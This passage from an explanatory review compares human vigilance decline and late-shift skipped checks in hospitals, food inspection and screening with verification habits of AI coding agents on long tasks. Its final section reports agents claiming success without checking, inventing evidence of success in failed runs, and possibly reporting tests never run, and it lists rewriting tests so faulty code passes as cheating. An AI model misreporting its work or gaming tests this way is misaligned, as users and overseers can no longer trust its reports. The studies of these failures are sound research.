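|---|---|---|---|---|
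| 1 | 595 | 9 minutes | 0.60 SD | Almost none |
| 2 | 99 | 18 minutes | 1.09 SD | 0.40 SD |

The first result looks stronger than it is, because people with feedback improved after the first block. From the second block to the last, their sensitivity still fell by only 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 for the others. The researchers also replaced false-alarm rates of zero with 1%, so some of the apparent loss of sensitivity in both groups may have been stricter reporting or lapses.

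In a third experiment, with 281 students at another university, feedback made no difference. These students performed better from the start than those in the earlier experiments. Robison and colleagues examined whether differences in reasoning ability could explain the result, and concluded that the effect of feedback depends on reasoning ability. Feedback may do little for people who already monitor their own performance well.

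The third experiment was also meant to test whether feedback motivates people or tells them that they are slipping when they haven't noticed. Feedback had no effect, so the results couldn't show which. If it works by telling people that they are slipping, the decrement is partly a failure of self-monitoring, like that of Bartlett's tired pilots, who thought they were improving.

### Straight roads and wandering minds

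Gerald Matthews and Paula Desmond (2002) found that fatigue harmed drivers' steering more on straight roads than on curves. They tired people in a driving simulator by giving them a demanding extra task, then measured their steering without it. If tired people lacked some resource, their steering should have suffered more on the curves, where driving is harder.

Matthews and Desmond concluded that tired drivers had trouble matching their effort to the demands of the road. Drivers can relax too much on straight roads, where the need for effort is less obvious than on curves. This is hard to explain by depletion alone, because drivers who could still manage the curves must have had enough capacity for the straights.

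The result does not mean that tired people always do better when the work is harder. Drivers can see a curve coming, whereas a faint signal on a screen is hard because the person watching may not see it at all. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, reports that both high and low demands can make vigilance worse. Depletion may explain the decline in some kinds of work, and underload in others.

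People's minds often wander during a dull task. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) supports theories in which off-task thoughts contribute to the decline in vigilance, but a correlation can't establish which comes first. People might also notice that they are doing badly, give up, and let their minds wander.

Older adults tend to do worse on many tests of attention, so if the vigilance decrement came from a limited resource, they might be expected to tire sooner. In *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults* (2022), however, older adults showed no decrement and had fewer off-task thoughts than younger adults. The differences the researchers measured did not fully explain why older adults lasted longer. *Strategy and Motivation, Rather Than Fatigue, Drive Age‐Related Differences in Sustained Attention* (2026) attributes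 such differences to how people approach the task and how much they care about it.

The choice to put in less effort is easier to see when people have something else to do. *Inattention over time-on-task*, a 2025 report of two studies, tracked how much people used other media while doing a task. Over time, they used other media more and performed worse. Both changes were smaller among people who had received motivating instructions. In the second study, the researchers also asked about motivation during the task, and it fell more slowly in that group.

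This is what Kurzban's theory predicts, and the behaviour is fairly clearly voluntary. We may learn little from it about Mackworth's volunteers, who had only their own thoughts to turn to. Some decline may not require human boredom. Klein and Feltmate describe a similar decline in the responses of jumping spiders, and caffeine made that decline smaller.

### Does a brain signal of control follow the slowing?

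If people slow down because they exert less control, a good measure of control in the brain should change as they slow. Borghetti and colleagues used frontal gamma rhythms as their measure of control in 34 people taking a ten-minute test. Participants pressed a key as soon as they saw a counter, which appeared after a delay of 2 to 10 seconds.

The researchers ranked each person's responses by speed and divided them into fifths. The fastest fifth included 155 responses from the first two minutes and 64 from the last two. The slowest fifth included 72 responses from the first two minutes, 128 from the fourth two-minute period and 108 from the last. People had slowed down but recovered slightly near the end.

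The gamma signal rose and fell over the same ten minutes but did not follow this pattern. Across 2,563 responses, it had almost no correlation with response time (−0.002). A strong signal on one trial did not predict a faster response on the next either. Only 4 of the 34 people individually showed a significant correlation. A measure of communication from the front of the brain to the back also did not change significantly over time.

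Borghetti and colleagues expected this because they thought motivation was only one cause of slowing. But a strong correlation would also have supported their theory, so the result is weak evidence for it. Gamma may be a poor measure of control, or something other than a loss of control may slow people in such a short, simple test.

The computer model that used the gamma signal from each trial still fitted people's responses better than the older model without it. A useful check would be to shuffle the gamma values across trials. If the model then fitted just as well, the improvement would come from adding variation to the model and not from measuring motivation.

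### How much of the loss is voluntary?

A tired person who recovers when offered a reward must have had some spare capacity, but she may still have lost some ability as well as willingness.

Suppose an operator can give a task at most 100 units of attention when she is fresh, and normally gives it 70. After two hours on watch, she can give at most 80 and is giving only 50. A bonus brings her back to 70, and her score returns to its original level. Her recovery shows that she could still give the 20 units she had stopped giving. It doesn't show that her limit has also fallen by 20, because the task needs only 70 units and she can still give 80.

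Researchers would have to offer her the same bonus when she is fresh and when she is tired, on a task that needs more than 80 units, to find the hidden loss. Gergelyfi and colleagues came closer to this test than experiments that add a reward only at the end, and they found a loss that money did not reverse.

The example also weakens Robison and colleagues' case against depletion. Capacity might shrink in both groups while people who get feedback use a larger share of what remains. Robison and colleagues' results count against a theory in which performance depends only on how much capacity is left, but they don't rule out falling capacity combined with adjustable effort. That combination is close to what compensatory control would look like in someone who was also losing ability.

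A reward can also restore effort that nobody chose to withdraw. An operator whose mind has drifted to her holiday may be neglecting the temperature trace without having decided to, or even noticing. A bonus might keep her from drifting by making the trace matter more to her. Her lapse was avoidable, but it was not a strategy, because she did not choose it as an easier way to work.

Vigilance research only partly supports the idea of a strategic shift. On short watches, people mostly start to report a signal only when they are surer of it, and they lapse more often. They can sometimes do better without resting. But some of the stricter reporting is probably sensible learning, and some lapses are probably involuntary. On longer watches, people probably do lose ability in at least some tasks.

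The decrement also fits poorly with the best-known part of Hockey's model, that people protect the main task. On Mackworth's clock, performance on the main task got worse, and there was no secondary task to neglect. Clegg and colleagues' results at five in the morning fit the model better. People kept up their steering, but they missed more red warning lights when the steering was difficult.

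## Do workers skip checks late in a shift?

A nurse on a 12-hour shift has dozens of small duties that she could drop while still giving every patient the right drug. Most people in vigilance experiments don't have so many side duties, so workplace records are a fairer test of whether people protect the main task at the expense of the rest. The records are also harder to interpret, because the work changes between the start and end of a shift.

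### Simpler methods for heavier traffic

Some of the earliest evidence that people simplify their work under load comes from French air traffic controllers. In *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, Sperandio (1978) argued that as traffic increases, controllers more often use methods that take less effort for the same task, and relax some of the standards they have set for themselves. Researchers usually summarize his findings as showing that controllers planned a separate route for each aircraft when there were few, but sent them all along standard routes when there were many, and so needed to know less about each.

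Suppose, using invented numbers, that a controller needs 10 units of effort to plan a separate route for an aircraft and 6 to assign a standard one. If she has 100 units available, she can plan separate routes for up to 10 aircraft. Separate routes for 15 aircraft would take 150 units, but standard routes would take only 90. The standard routes still achieve her main goal of keeping the aircraft safely apart, although some aircraft fly further than they need to.

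This low-effort strategy isn't neglect. Sperandio thought that controllers changed methods to avoid sudden overload and to delay the point at which they could handle no more traffic. An experienced controller who simplifies early is managing her workload well, whereas one who insists on planning separate routes for all 15 aircraft is a cause for concern.

The controller's switch to standard routes could be a response to heavy traffic or to the hours she has worked. If she goes back to planning separate routes when traffic thins out at the end of her shift, she was responding to the traffic. If she still uses standard routes for three aircraft, when that morning she would have planned a route for each, tiredness is a better explanation.

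Records that compare only early and late work can't show whether workers skip more checks because they have been working longer or because they are busier later in the shift. Suppose a plant operator checks a second gauge in 90% of quiet cycles and 60% of busy ones, whatever the hour. If 80% of cycles are quiet early in the shift but only 40% are quiet later, her overall rate of checking falls from 84% to 72% solely because more of the later cycles are busy.

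Heavy traffic leads the controller to switch to a method that takes less effort. This reduces her load, so she may feel only slightly more strain when traffic doubles. Sperandio suggested that researchers could use the change of method as an indirect sign of load. But on a long shift, tiredness might cause the same change, so the sign is reliable only when researchers compare controllers who have been working for the same length of time.

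### Cleaning hands over a 12-hour shift

The largest body of evidence on hours worked concerns hand cleaning in hospitals. Hand cleaning is like a check in that it takes a few seconds, rarely makes a visible difference, and mostly prevents harm to someone else, although it doesn't verify earlier work.

*The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) tracked 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals over more than 13.7 million occasions when they should have cleaned their hands. About two-thirds were nurses, according to Newswise's *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward end of shift, study finds*. The caregivers wore radio badges and knew they were being monitored. Sensors in the soap and sanitizer dispensers recorded whether they cleaned their hands when they entered or left a patient's room.

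Caregivers' compliance with hand-cleaning rules fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. PSNet's summary *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015) gives the rate as about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last. By the end of the shift, caregivers were doing roughly a fifth less of the required hand cleaning than at the start. Dai and colleagues found that the decline was steeper during more intense shifts and after a week of longer hours. Compliance was higher after longer breaks between shifts.

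According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When taking a break could mean life or death*, the researchers regarded hand cleaning as a secondary task and patient care, the work most directly tied to the job's output, as the primary one. The badges did not measure the quality of that care, so the results show that caregivers neglected a secondary task but not whether they kept up the primary one.

Better hand-cleaning compliance would probably prevent fewer infections than the researchers suggested. They estimated that raising compliance by 8.7 percentage points could prevent up to 1.2 million infections a year in the United States, using a Swiss finding that each extra point prevented 3.9 infections per 1,000 patients. On that basis, 8.7 points would prevent about 34 infections per 1,000 patients. But Knowledge at Wharton reports that only one hospital patient in 20, or 50 per 1,000, gets an infection.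 Caregivers would therefore have to prevent two-thirds of all infections while still failing to clean their hands about half the times they should, which is hard to believe.

### Nights that went the other way

*Drastic hourly changes in hand hygiene workload and performance rates*, by Moore, Arbogast and colleagues, analysed about 243 million room entries and exits in ten hospitals. The number of dispenser uses per 100 entries and exits was highest, at 50, between 6 and 7 a.m. It fell during the day shift to about 38 at 5 p.m., but rose steadily during the night shift. If hours at work were the main cause of the daytime decline, the rate should have fallen at night too.

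Night staff cleaned their hands more often as the hours passed, and Moore and colleagues thought this was because a lighter workload gave them more time to do it. At the start of the night shift, people went in and out of patients' rooms about 150 times an hour in each hospital unit. By 3 a.m. this had fallen to about 50.

Workload doesn't fully explain the daytime pattern, however. Traffic through the rooms was heaviest at about 10 a.m., seven hours before hand cleaning reached its lowest point. Something else must have kept the rate falling through the afternoon. Tiredness could have done so, but Moore and colleagues also suggest that repeated cleaning makes people's skin sore, which would give even a rested nurse a reason to skip the sanitizer.

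The system also counted everyone who passed through a door, including patients and visitors. If visitors come mainly by day and clean their hands less than staff do, the rate could fall in the afternoon and rise at night even if staff behaved the same way throughout. Some of the early-morning peak may come from day staff arriving fresh for work. Dai and colleagues avoided these problems by following individual caregivers.

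Moore and colleagues object that Dai's team pooled day and night shifts. Suppose the night-time rise is as large as the daytime fall of about 12 points. About 65% of the room entries and exits in Moore's data came from day shifts, so a pooled average would fall by three to four points over a shift even if hours worked made no difference. That is less than half of the 8.7-point fall that Dai's team found. Katherine Milkman, a member of Dai's team, also told Knowledge at Wharton that neither the time of day nor the particular shift accounts for the decline. Hours worked probably do have some effect, but the evidence would be more convincing if Dai's team had shown the same fall separately for night workers.

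*The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* links compliance in intensive care units to the immediate workload. Across 42,349 observed opportunities, compliance stayed roughly steady up to about 30 opportunities an hour, then fell. This resembles the behavior of Sperandio's controllers, or workers reaching the limit of their effort budget. Nurses accounted for a smaller share of the opportunities at busy times, but the researchers adjusted for this, as well as for glove use and whether the patient was in isolation.

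### Food inspectors through the day

Hospital workers neglected a secondary duty, but a study of food inspectors tested what happens to the main task. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel analysed 12,017 inspections of restaurants and other food businesses by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois, and Camden County in New Jersey. They asked whether the number of violations inspectors cited depended on how long they had already spent inspecting that day.

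In the *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel report that inspectors cited an average of 3.73% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. After three hours, they cited about 11% fewer. Inspectors cited an average of 2.4 violations per inspection, so this is about one fewer violation for every four inspections. They also spent 3.1% less time on an inspection for each earlier hour, and cited fewer violations per hour on site.

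The effect on the whole system is smaller, because about three-quarters of the inspections were an inspector's first or second of the day. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, a working paper that counted earlier inspections instead of hours, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) estimated that removing this effect would increase citations by 3.1%. The published version gives an increase of 11% for removing both the loss during the day and the loss when inspectors risk finishing late, and doubling the tendency to look harder after a bad inspection.

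This result doesn't fit the simplest version of Hockey's model, because inspectors did worse at finding violations even though that is their main job and anyone can see how many they cite. Ibanez and Toffel contrast this with the task Dai's team studied, which was secondary and largely hidden from other people.

There is only weak evidence that inspectors protected the most important part of the job. For each hour they had already worked, they cited 4.3% fewer noncritical violations, such as failures to use gloves properly, but only 2.9% fewer critical ones, which contribute more directly to illness. This pattern matches the model's prediction, but the margins of error are wide enough that the gap could easily be due to chance.

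Inspectors also cited about 5% fewer violations when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time. They finished these inspections 4.3% faster but found violations at about the same pace. Ibanez and Toffel concluded that the inspectors were trying to avoid working late, not slowing down from fatigue. This drop in citations was less robust than the decline through the day. In the working paper, it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the exact hour, which is unsurprising because inspections that risk running late are nearly always in the same part of the day.

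Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited about 8% more violations right after visiting a business where conditions had clearly got worse. Two hours of inspecting reduced citations by about the same amount. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that the earlier visit affects an inspector's mood and her expectations about how well businesses follow the rules. If a bad visit can make her look harder at the next business, she probably has effort to spare and could find some of the violations she misses at other times.

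In the supplement, longer breaks between inspections during the day had no detectable effect on citations, although the estimate was imprecise. Longer overnight breaks were associated with slightly more citations, but the evidence was borderline. Dai's team found clearer signs of recovery between shifts.

### Discharge notes on busy days

Hospital physicians mainly treat patients, but they must also write a discharge note when a patient leaves. Writing the note takes time from treatment and has little visible effect on the patient. *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement* (Powell, Savin and Savva, 2012) tested whether these notes get worse on busy days, using records from 2006 to 2010 in the trauma department of a large city hospital.

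They used billing records, which depend on the physicians' notes, instead of reading the notes themselves. After a patient goes home, a professional coder turns the note into diagnosis codes, and software uses these to put the patient in a payment category. If the physician leaves out a complication, the patient may end up in a low-severity category. The high-severity category pays 47.8% more on average.

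Patients were 15% more likely to get a high-severity code if their physician discharged only one patient that day than if she discharged three or more. Powell and colleagues estimated that the department lost about 1.1% of its annual revenue as a result, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.9%. The department's overall workload made no apparent difference, which fits their view that physicians don't share paperwork, so each one's notes depend on her own workload.

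The effect was smaller for conditions that the department saw often. Powell and colleagues think that physicians already know what to write in those cases, whereas they have to look things up for an unusual one. In Hockey's terms, a familiar note needs so little effort that it may fit within the budget even on a busy day.

The trauma department was a good choice for this study. Victims of accidents and violence can't choose when to arrive, and whichever physician is on duty treats them. A team also helps decide when each patient is ready to leave, so a physician has less freedom to postpone difficult discharges until a quiet day. The coders work for the whole hospital and often process notes some time later, so a physician's busy day should not make them careless.

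Physicians with more time might exaggerate how ill their patients were, in which case the notes written under heavy workloads would be the accurate ones. Powell and colleagues considered this unlikely at a nonprofit hospital under strict auditing. They didn't measure whether physicians protected treatment while neglecting the notes, which matters more for Hockey's model. However, they describe a 2009 study by Diwas Kc and Christian Terwiesch in which heavier loads made hospital care faster but increased deaths, so treatment may suffer along with the notes.

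The result also concerns workload rather than time on task. A physician who discharges four patients before lunch has a heavy workload but has not worked long hours. Her sparse notes are more like the standard routes that Sperandio's controllers used than the late-shift lapses of Dai's caregivers, although sparse notes are a worse outcome than standard routes.

### Cancer readers who did not get worse

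In England, two readers separately examine each woman's breast-screening X-rays, usually in batches of up to about 40 women. Each reader has to find a handful of cancers among hundreds of healthy women, so vigilance seems likely to decline. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested having one reader go through the batch in reverse order. If readers become less alert towards the end of a batch, this should ensure that at least one of them is alert for each woman.

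The trial covered almost 1.2 million women and 360 readers at 46 centres. For each batch, software randomly assigned the two readers to work in the same order or in opposite orders. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order. The results ruled out a benefit from opposite orders of more than about 0.04 percentage points.

Before the trial, the researchers examined three years of routine records from eight centres. Detection varied with time on task in a way that suggested reading in opposite orders might find one more cancer for every 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The much larger randomized trial ruled out a benefit of that size, which shows that patterns in routine records can be misleading even when they come from the same kind of work.

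Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also analysed how individual readers did as they worked through a batch. HealthManagement (2016) quotes their conclusion that cancer detection did not fall with time on task. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that readers called back fewer women for further tests as they went on, and that this continued for up to 60 cases. NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time* describes this as an improvement. Readers seem to have got better at telling healthy women from those who needed tests, perhaps because a run of similar images helped them compare. If they had only become stricter about what counts as suspicious, they should also have missed more cancers.

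The trial provides little evidence about long shifts because batches were fairly short, with a median of 35 women. In most centres, the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision, which might hide some lapses in the combined result but not in the analysis of individual first readers.

### Airport screeners and telephone nurses

Airport security officers have also done better than regulators feared. European rules require them to stop screening X-ray images of bags after 20 minutes and take a break or change tasks. Daniela Buser and colleagues reported in 2023 on a four-month field study at an international airport, in which 22 officers screened for up to an hour at a time and 19 others kept to the 20-minute limit. The researchers measured how many inserted threat images the officers detected.

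Threat detection stayed steady over the hour when the load was light or average. Under a heavy load, officers inspected bags faster as the hour went on and missed more threats. Hockey's model can explain this if only the heavy load took officers past their effort budgets. The officers gave up some accuracy on the main task to keep the queue moving. If they had treated speed as the less important goal, we would expect them to have let the queue grow instead.

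In 2025, David Andersson and colleagues published a large test of decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions makes later ones worse. They studied medical professionals at a national telephone service who judged how urgently callers needed care. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, predicting that tired staff would fall back on their usual judgment and rate cases as more urgent, the cautious choice.

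Neither happened. The results were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the effect the researchers predicted. The researchers focused on parts of the data where the service's scheduling made tiredness close to random, which reduces the risk that different kinds of callers came late in a shift.

Andersson's team looked directly for one low-effort strategy, falling back on a usual answer, and the result is good evidence that staff didn't use it. Staff may have saved effort in other ways, such as asking fewer questions or keeping poorer notes. They may also have protected the main task by trying harder, as Hockey's model predicts, which could explain why urgency ratings didn't change.

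### What else changes between early and late work?

A comparison of early and late work can be misleading for at least five reasons:

| What changes | How it can look like fatigue | What helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Sleepiness, visitors and mealtimes follow the clock | Comparing people at the same hour who started at different times |
| Mix of cases | Easy or hopeless cases tend to come late | Random order, or the same worker on the same kind of case |
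| Queues | People hurry when more work is waiting | Comparing early and late work under the same load |
| Deadlines | People hurry to finish on time | Separating hours worked from time left |
| Learning | People find out that a check rarely finds anything | Seeing whether checking recovers after rest |

A well-known study of judges shows how a changing mix of cases can complicate the evidence for fatigue. The 2011 study, as Ibanez and Toffel describe it, found that eight judges denied parole more often as they made more decisions, and that a break for food reduced this tendency. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later pointed out that decisions to grant a request take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break will appear to become harsher even if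 they aren't tired.

Ibanez and Toffel controlled for the mix of cases by comparing the same inspector's visits to the same business on different days. They also checked whether inspectors left the cleaner businesses until last. If anything, businesses with more past violations were inspected very slightly later in the day, which would make the decline harder to find. The comparison doesn't rule out changes within a business over the day, such as how busy the kitchen is. The inspectors they interviewed thought hygiene was more likely to worsen than improve as the day went on.

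Taylor-Phillips and colleagues solved this more simply, by reversing the order of half of the readings at random. A woman's images were then as likely to come near the beginning of a batch as near the end, so differences between women who attended early and late in the day could not be mistaken for a change in the reader.

The effect of time of day is harder to separate from that of hours worked, because most people on a shift start together. It also differs between studies. In *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance*, observers in four hospital units saw staff clean their hands on 83% of occasions at night, compared with 52% in the morning, but the night figure is based on only 69 occasions. In *Hand hygiene compliance in a Brazilian COVID-19 unit*, compliance was worst at night. Local differences in staffing, visitors and patients may matter more than time of day.

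The best way to rule out learning is to see what happens after rest. A nurse who has learned that skipping the sanitizer has no visible consequences should still know it the next morning. If she cleans her hands more after a longer rest, as the caregivers in Dai's study did, fatigue is a better explanation. Part of the improvement may not be due to rest, because someone who has an unusually bad end to one shift will probably do better on the next anyway, but that doesn't explain why longer breaks helped more.

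### Has anyone measured the main task, the dropped check and effort together?

To support Hockey's account fully, a study of real work would have to show that the same people kept up their main task, neglected something less important and made more effort. None of the workplace studies measured all three:

| Study | Main task | Less important duty | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Patient care, not measured | Hand cleaning got worse | Not measured |
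| Ibanez and Toffel | Finding violations got worse | Noncritical violations perhaps suffered more | Not measured, though inspections got shorter |
| Powell and colleagues | Treatment, not measured | Notes apparently got worse | Not measured |
| Taylor-Phillips and colleagues | Cancer detection held up | None studied | Not measured |

The two studies with the clearest neglect of a secondary duty therefore have no measure of the main task, and the study in which performance on the main task did not decline has no secondary duty. Together they don't establish that workers protect the main task while neglecting secondary duties, because the people in these studies were doing different jobs. Nurses who stop cleaning their hands may also be making more mistakes with drugs.

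The lack of effort measures matters just as much, because inspectors who cite fewer violations might be trying as hard as ever and achieving less, or might have decided to try less hard. Shorter inspections favour the second explanation, but a tired inspector could also stop sooner because she no longer notices things to look at. The Hull group's simulator could record the main result, the neglected tasks and people's effort ratings in the same session, so the group's small experiments are more direct evidence for the model than millions of badge readings.

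A hospital could come close to this without a simulator. It could combine badge data on hand cleaning with records of drug errors, and ask nurses to rate their effort at random moments during the shift. If some nurses started at 7 a.m. and others at 11 a.m., researchers could compare the two groups in the same ward at 3 p.m., when both face the same load but one has worked eight hours and the other four. Hockey's model predicts that the nurses who started earlier would report more effort and clean their hands less, but make no more drug errors. If they also made more drug errors, they would not be protecting the main task. If they cleaned their hands as often as the others, the afternoon decline would have more to do with the ward than with the length of the shift.

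## Do AI agents skip checks late in long tasks, and for the same reasons?

Researchers have much fuller records of AI agents than hospital badges provide of nurses. A badge can record whether a nurse cleaned her hands, but not whether she gave the right drug. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task through repeated actions with tools, such as editing a file or running a program. Its trajectory is the full sequence of its outputs, actions and observations, so researchers can see what it changed, what it tested and whether the result was right. They have no comparable record of effort, and it isn't clear what effort would mean for a language model beyond the computation it uses.

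These trajectories show that agents often leave work unchecked. There is much less evidence that they check less because a task has gone on for a long time, and little reason so far to think the cause is anything like human fatigue.

### What counts as a skipped check?

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the way a calendar program handles time zones. The agent edits one file and runs the tests, which pass. It edits a second file and runs them again. Twenty actions later, it changes a function that both files use and submits its work without running anything. It has skipped a verification step, because an available check could have tested that change and the agent finished without running it.

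Some edits don't need a check. Rerunning every test after correcting a spelling mistake in a comment wastes time, and *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) deals with agents that check more than a task requires. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand which changes an agent should test.

They also need to decide how to count skipped checks. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, call a run unverified if the agent changed the program and no passing test followed its last change. The calendar run counts as unverified under this rule. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, instead ask whether the agent runs a check after each round of editing, before the next round begins or the run ends. By their measure, the calendar agent checked two edits out of three.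 An agent that made all three edits and then tested them together would score only one out of three, even though it submitted fully tested code.

The total number of tests is even less informative about whether an agent checked its last edit. *SWE-Trail* (2026) compares several ways of collecting trajectories for training coding agents. The number of checks per run stayed roughly the same, but the share of runs with a check after the final edit rose.

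Several other faults can look like a skipped check from the outside:

| What the calendar agent does | What to call it |
|---|---|
| Finishes the fix but submits it untested | Skipped check |
| Submits with half of the requested fix still to do | Stopping early |
| Runs tests that miss the fault, or dismisses a test that finds it | Failed check |
| Runs nothing but reports that the tests passed | False report |
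| Rewrites the tests so that faulty code will pass | Deliberate cheating, if it did so to get credit |

Agents can stop too late as well as too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes agents that hand a problem back before gathering enough evidence from agents that persist after the evidence shows they need outside help. An agent may also settle on one reading of a problem early and then work on it for a long time. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) found that similarity between repeated runs at the fourth step was associated with more consistent behaviour later, but did not indicate whether the answer was right.

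The categories can be hard to tell apart. Badertdinov and Golubev's rule counts a run as unverified whether it skips checks or ends with a failing test. In a real session described in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked. The agent reported that it had run checks and that all ten parts were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column. The agent may have reported checks that it never ran, or run checks that didn't touch the missing column.

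### How often do agents leave work unchecked?

In experiments with seven coding models, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that a recognized check followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing rounds. These figures exaggerate the problem, because a single test at the end may cover many edits. But they suggest that agents generally don't start out checking every change and then stop.

Robot control offers a clearer example of a skipped final check. *RUIBench* (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, operate robots. The agent claimed success in 82.1% of the failed runs with Claude Code and 70.9% of those with Codex. The agents made most of these claims without looking at the scene again, yet a fresh model could detect many of the failures from the final images.

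An agent can also skip a check and still pass the tests, so the omission may not show up in its score. *AgentLens* (2026) identified 122 "lucky passes", in which a coding agent passed the official tests despite a flawed process. Missing verification was one of the flaws in 94.3% of them. This figure doesn't measure how often successful agents skip checks, because these runs were selected for their flawed process.

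In a November 2026 study, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. Most of the tasks were questions to answer. They labelled the failures with categories that Mert Cemri and colleagues had introduced in their 2025 paper "Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" Three of the categories concern checking or stopping too early:

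| Category | Failed runs, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Premature termination | 22 |
| No or incomplete verification | 44 |
| Incorrect verification | 44 |

A run could fall into more than one category. Poor checks were as common as missing ones, so counting only how often agents check would leave out much of the problem. A language model assigned the labels, which were not separately compared with human labels in these categories. The sample contained no successful runs, so we can't tell from these numbers whether successful agents check more.

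### Did agents stop early in UltraHorizon?

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of agents stopping early. It places agents in three worlds with hidden rules, where they have to run experiments, form a theory of the rules and submit it. In the first world, the agent moves around a grid and works out how each of five letters affects its score or energy. In the second, it enters pairs of letter sequences and works out the five rules that transform them. In the third, it breeds alien organisms in a laboratory.

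Luo and colleagues tested five models in two ways. Either an agent had to carry out a fixed number of experiments, or it could submit whenever it liked. In the sequence world, every model did far less when it could choose:

| Model | Average tool calls, fixed length | Average tool calls, free to stop |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 54 | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 67 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 23 |
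| Qwen3-235B | 99 | 25 |

Qwen's score in this world fell by 6.4 points, which fits the researchers' view that some agents give up before testing their theories properly. In the breeding laboratory, though, Gemini made fewer than half as many tool calls when it was free to stop, and its score rose by about four points. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed length had been too short for Gemini, but that is hard to reconcile with it making fewer calls when it could choose when to stop.

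Extra steps didn't reliably help either. GLM-4.5 scored 7.3 in the grid world with up to 125 steps and 6.6 with up to 150. In the laboratory it did best with the smallest limit, 25 steps. An agent that can't use more experiments well loses little by stopping early. These models also date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them.

To test whether length itself was the problem, the researchers varied the number of hidden rules in the grid from one to five. GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% to 5.6%, and they concluded that agents struggle to sustain reasoning over a long task. The percentages give a misleading impression, though, because the maximum score grew by 20 points with each added rule:

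| Hidden rules | Score as a percentage | Maximum points | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 20 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 60 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 80 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 100 | 5.6 |

With two or more rules, the agent made more tool calls as the number of rules increased, but it earned the same number of points. This could be because it got worse as it went on, or because it could discover only a little about this world at any stage.

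### Does checking decline as a run gets longer?

None of the 2026 studies described here compares how often agents check changes of equal difficulty made early and late in a task, so they can't establish whether agents skip checks late in long tasks, or why.

Counting tests at each stage of ordinary runs would be misleading. According to *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents spend their first few steps mostly reading and searching, and later steps mostly writing and running code. Checking would therefore seem to increase over time because there is nothing to test at the start. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) avoids this problem by looking only at checks that come after the agent's first complete solution. This suits the study of final checks, but it leaves no early period for comparison.

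Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If agents check less in long runs, they may be responding to the difficulties that made the runs long rather than to length itself.

Some evidence does suggest that agents are weak at the end of tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 terminal tasks that one agent failed and concludes that the agent mostly kept track of its progress but had no reliable way to verify that it had finished. In three of these tasks, the agent noticed a discrepancy while checking its work but attributed it to something outside the work, and the official tests later failed on that same point. But finished work can only be checked at the end, so this finding does not show that the agent had been more careful earlier.

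Other evidence suggests that the most damaging omissions come early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by 21 combinations of model and harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. In half of the runs, the decisive error came by step 7, though the median run lasted 27 steps. The most common trigger, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption.

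In one run, an agent tried to enter a project folder, but the command failed without an error message. The agent continued as if it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The problem surfaced only at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site. A one-line check at step 2 would have prevented this, and fatigue is very unlikely to explain skipping a check that early in the task.

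Agents sometimes check a great deal late in failed runs. Zhao and colleagues marked the point in each failed run after which the agent never recovered. In 28% of these runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome. Agents invented evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. These false reports clustered late, with 84% beginning at or after the point of no recovery. Their timing ties them more closely to failure than to task length.

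*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of task length. Ten coding agents built software features in 2 to 10 successive stages, each in one continuous session, and were not told whether earlier stages had passed. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages but produced a fully working feature only 28.5% of the time. However, among runs that had passed every earlier stage, the pass rate for later stages stayed between 66.6% and 77.7%, with no downward trend.

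An earlier failure made much more difference. Agents got the new behaviour right in 70.2% of stages that followed a pass, but only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Part of the gap arises because weaker agents, and agents on harder tasks, fail more often at every stage. Among agents facing the same stage of the same task, the rates were still 72.6% after a pass and 29.0% after a failure.

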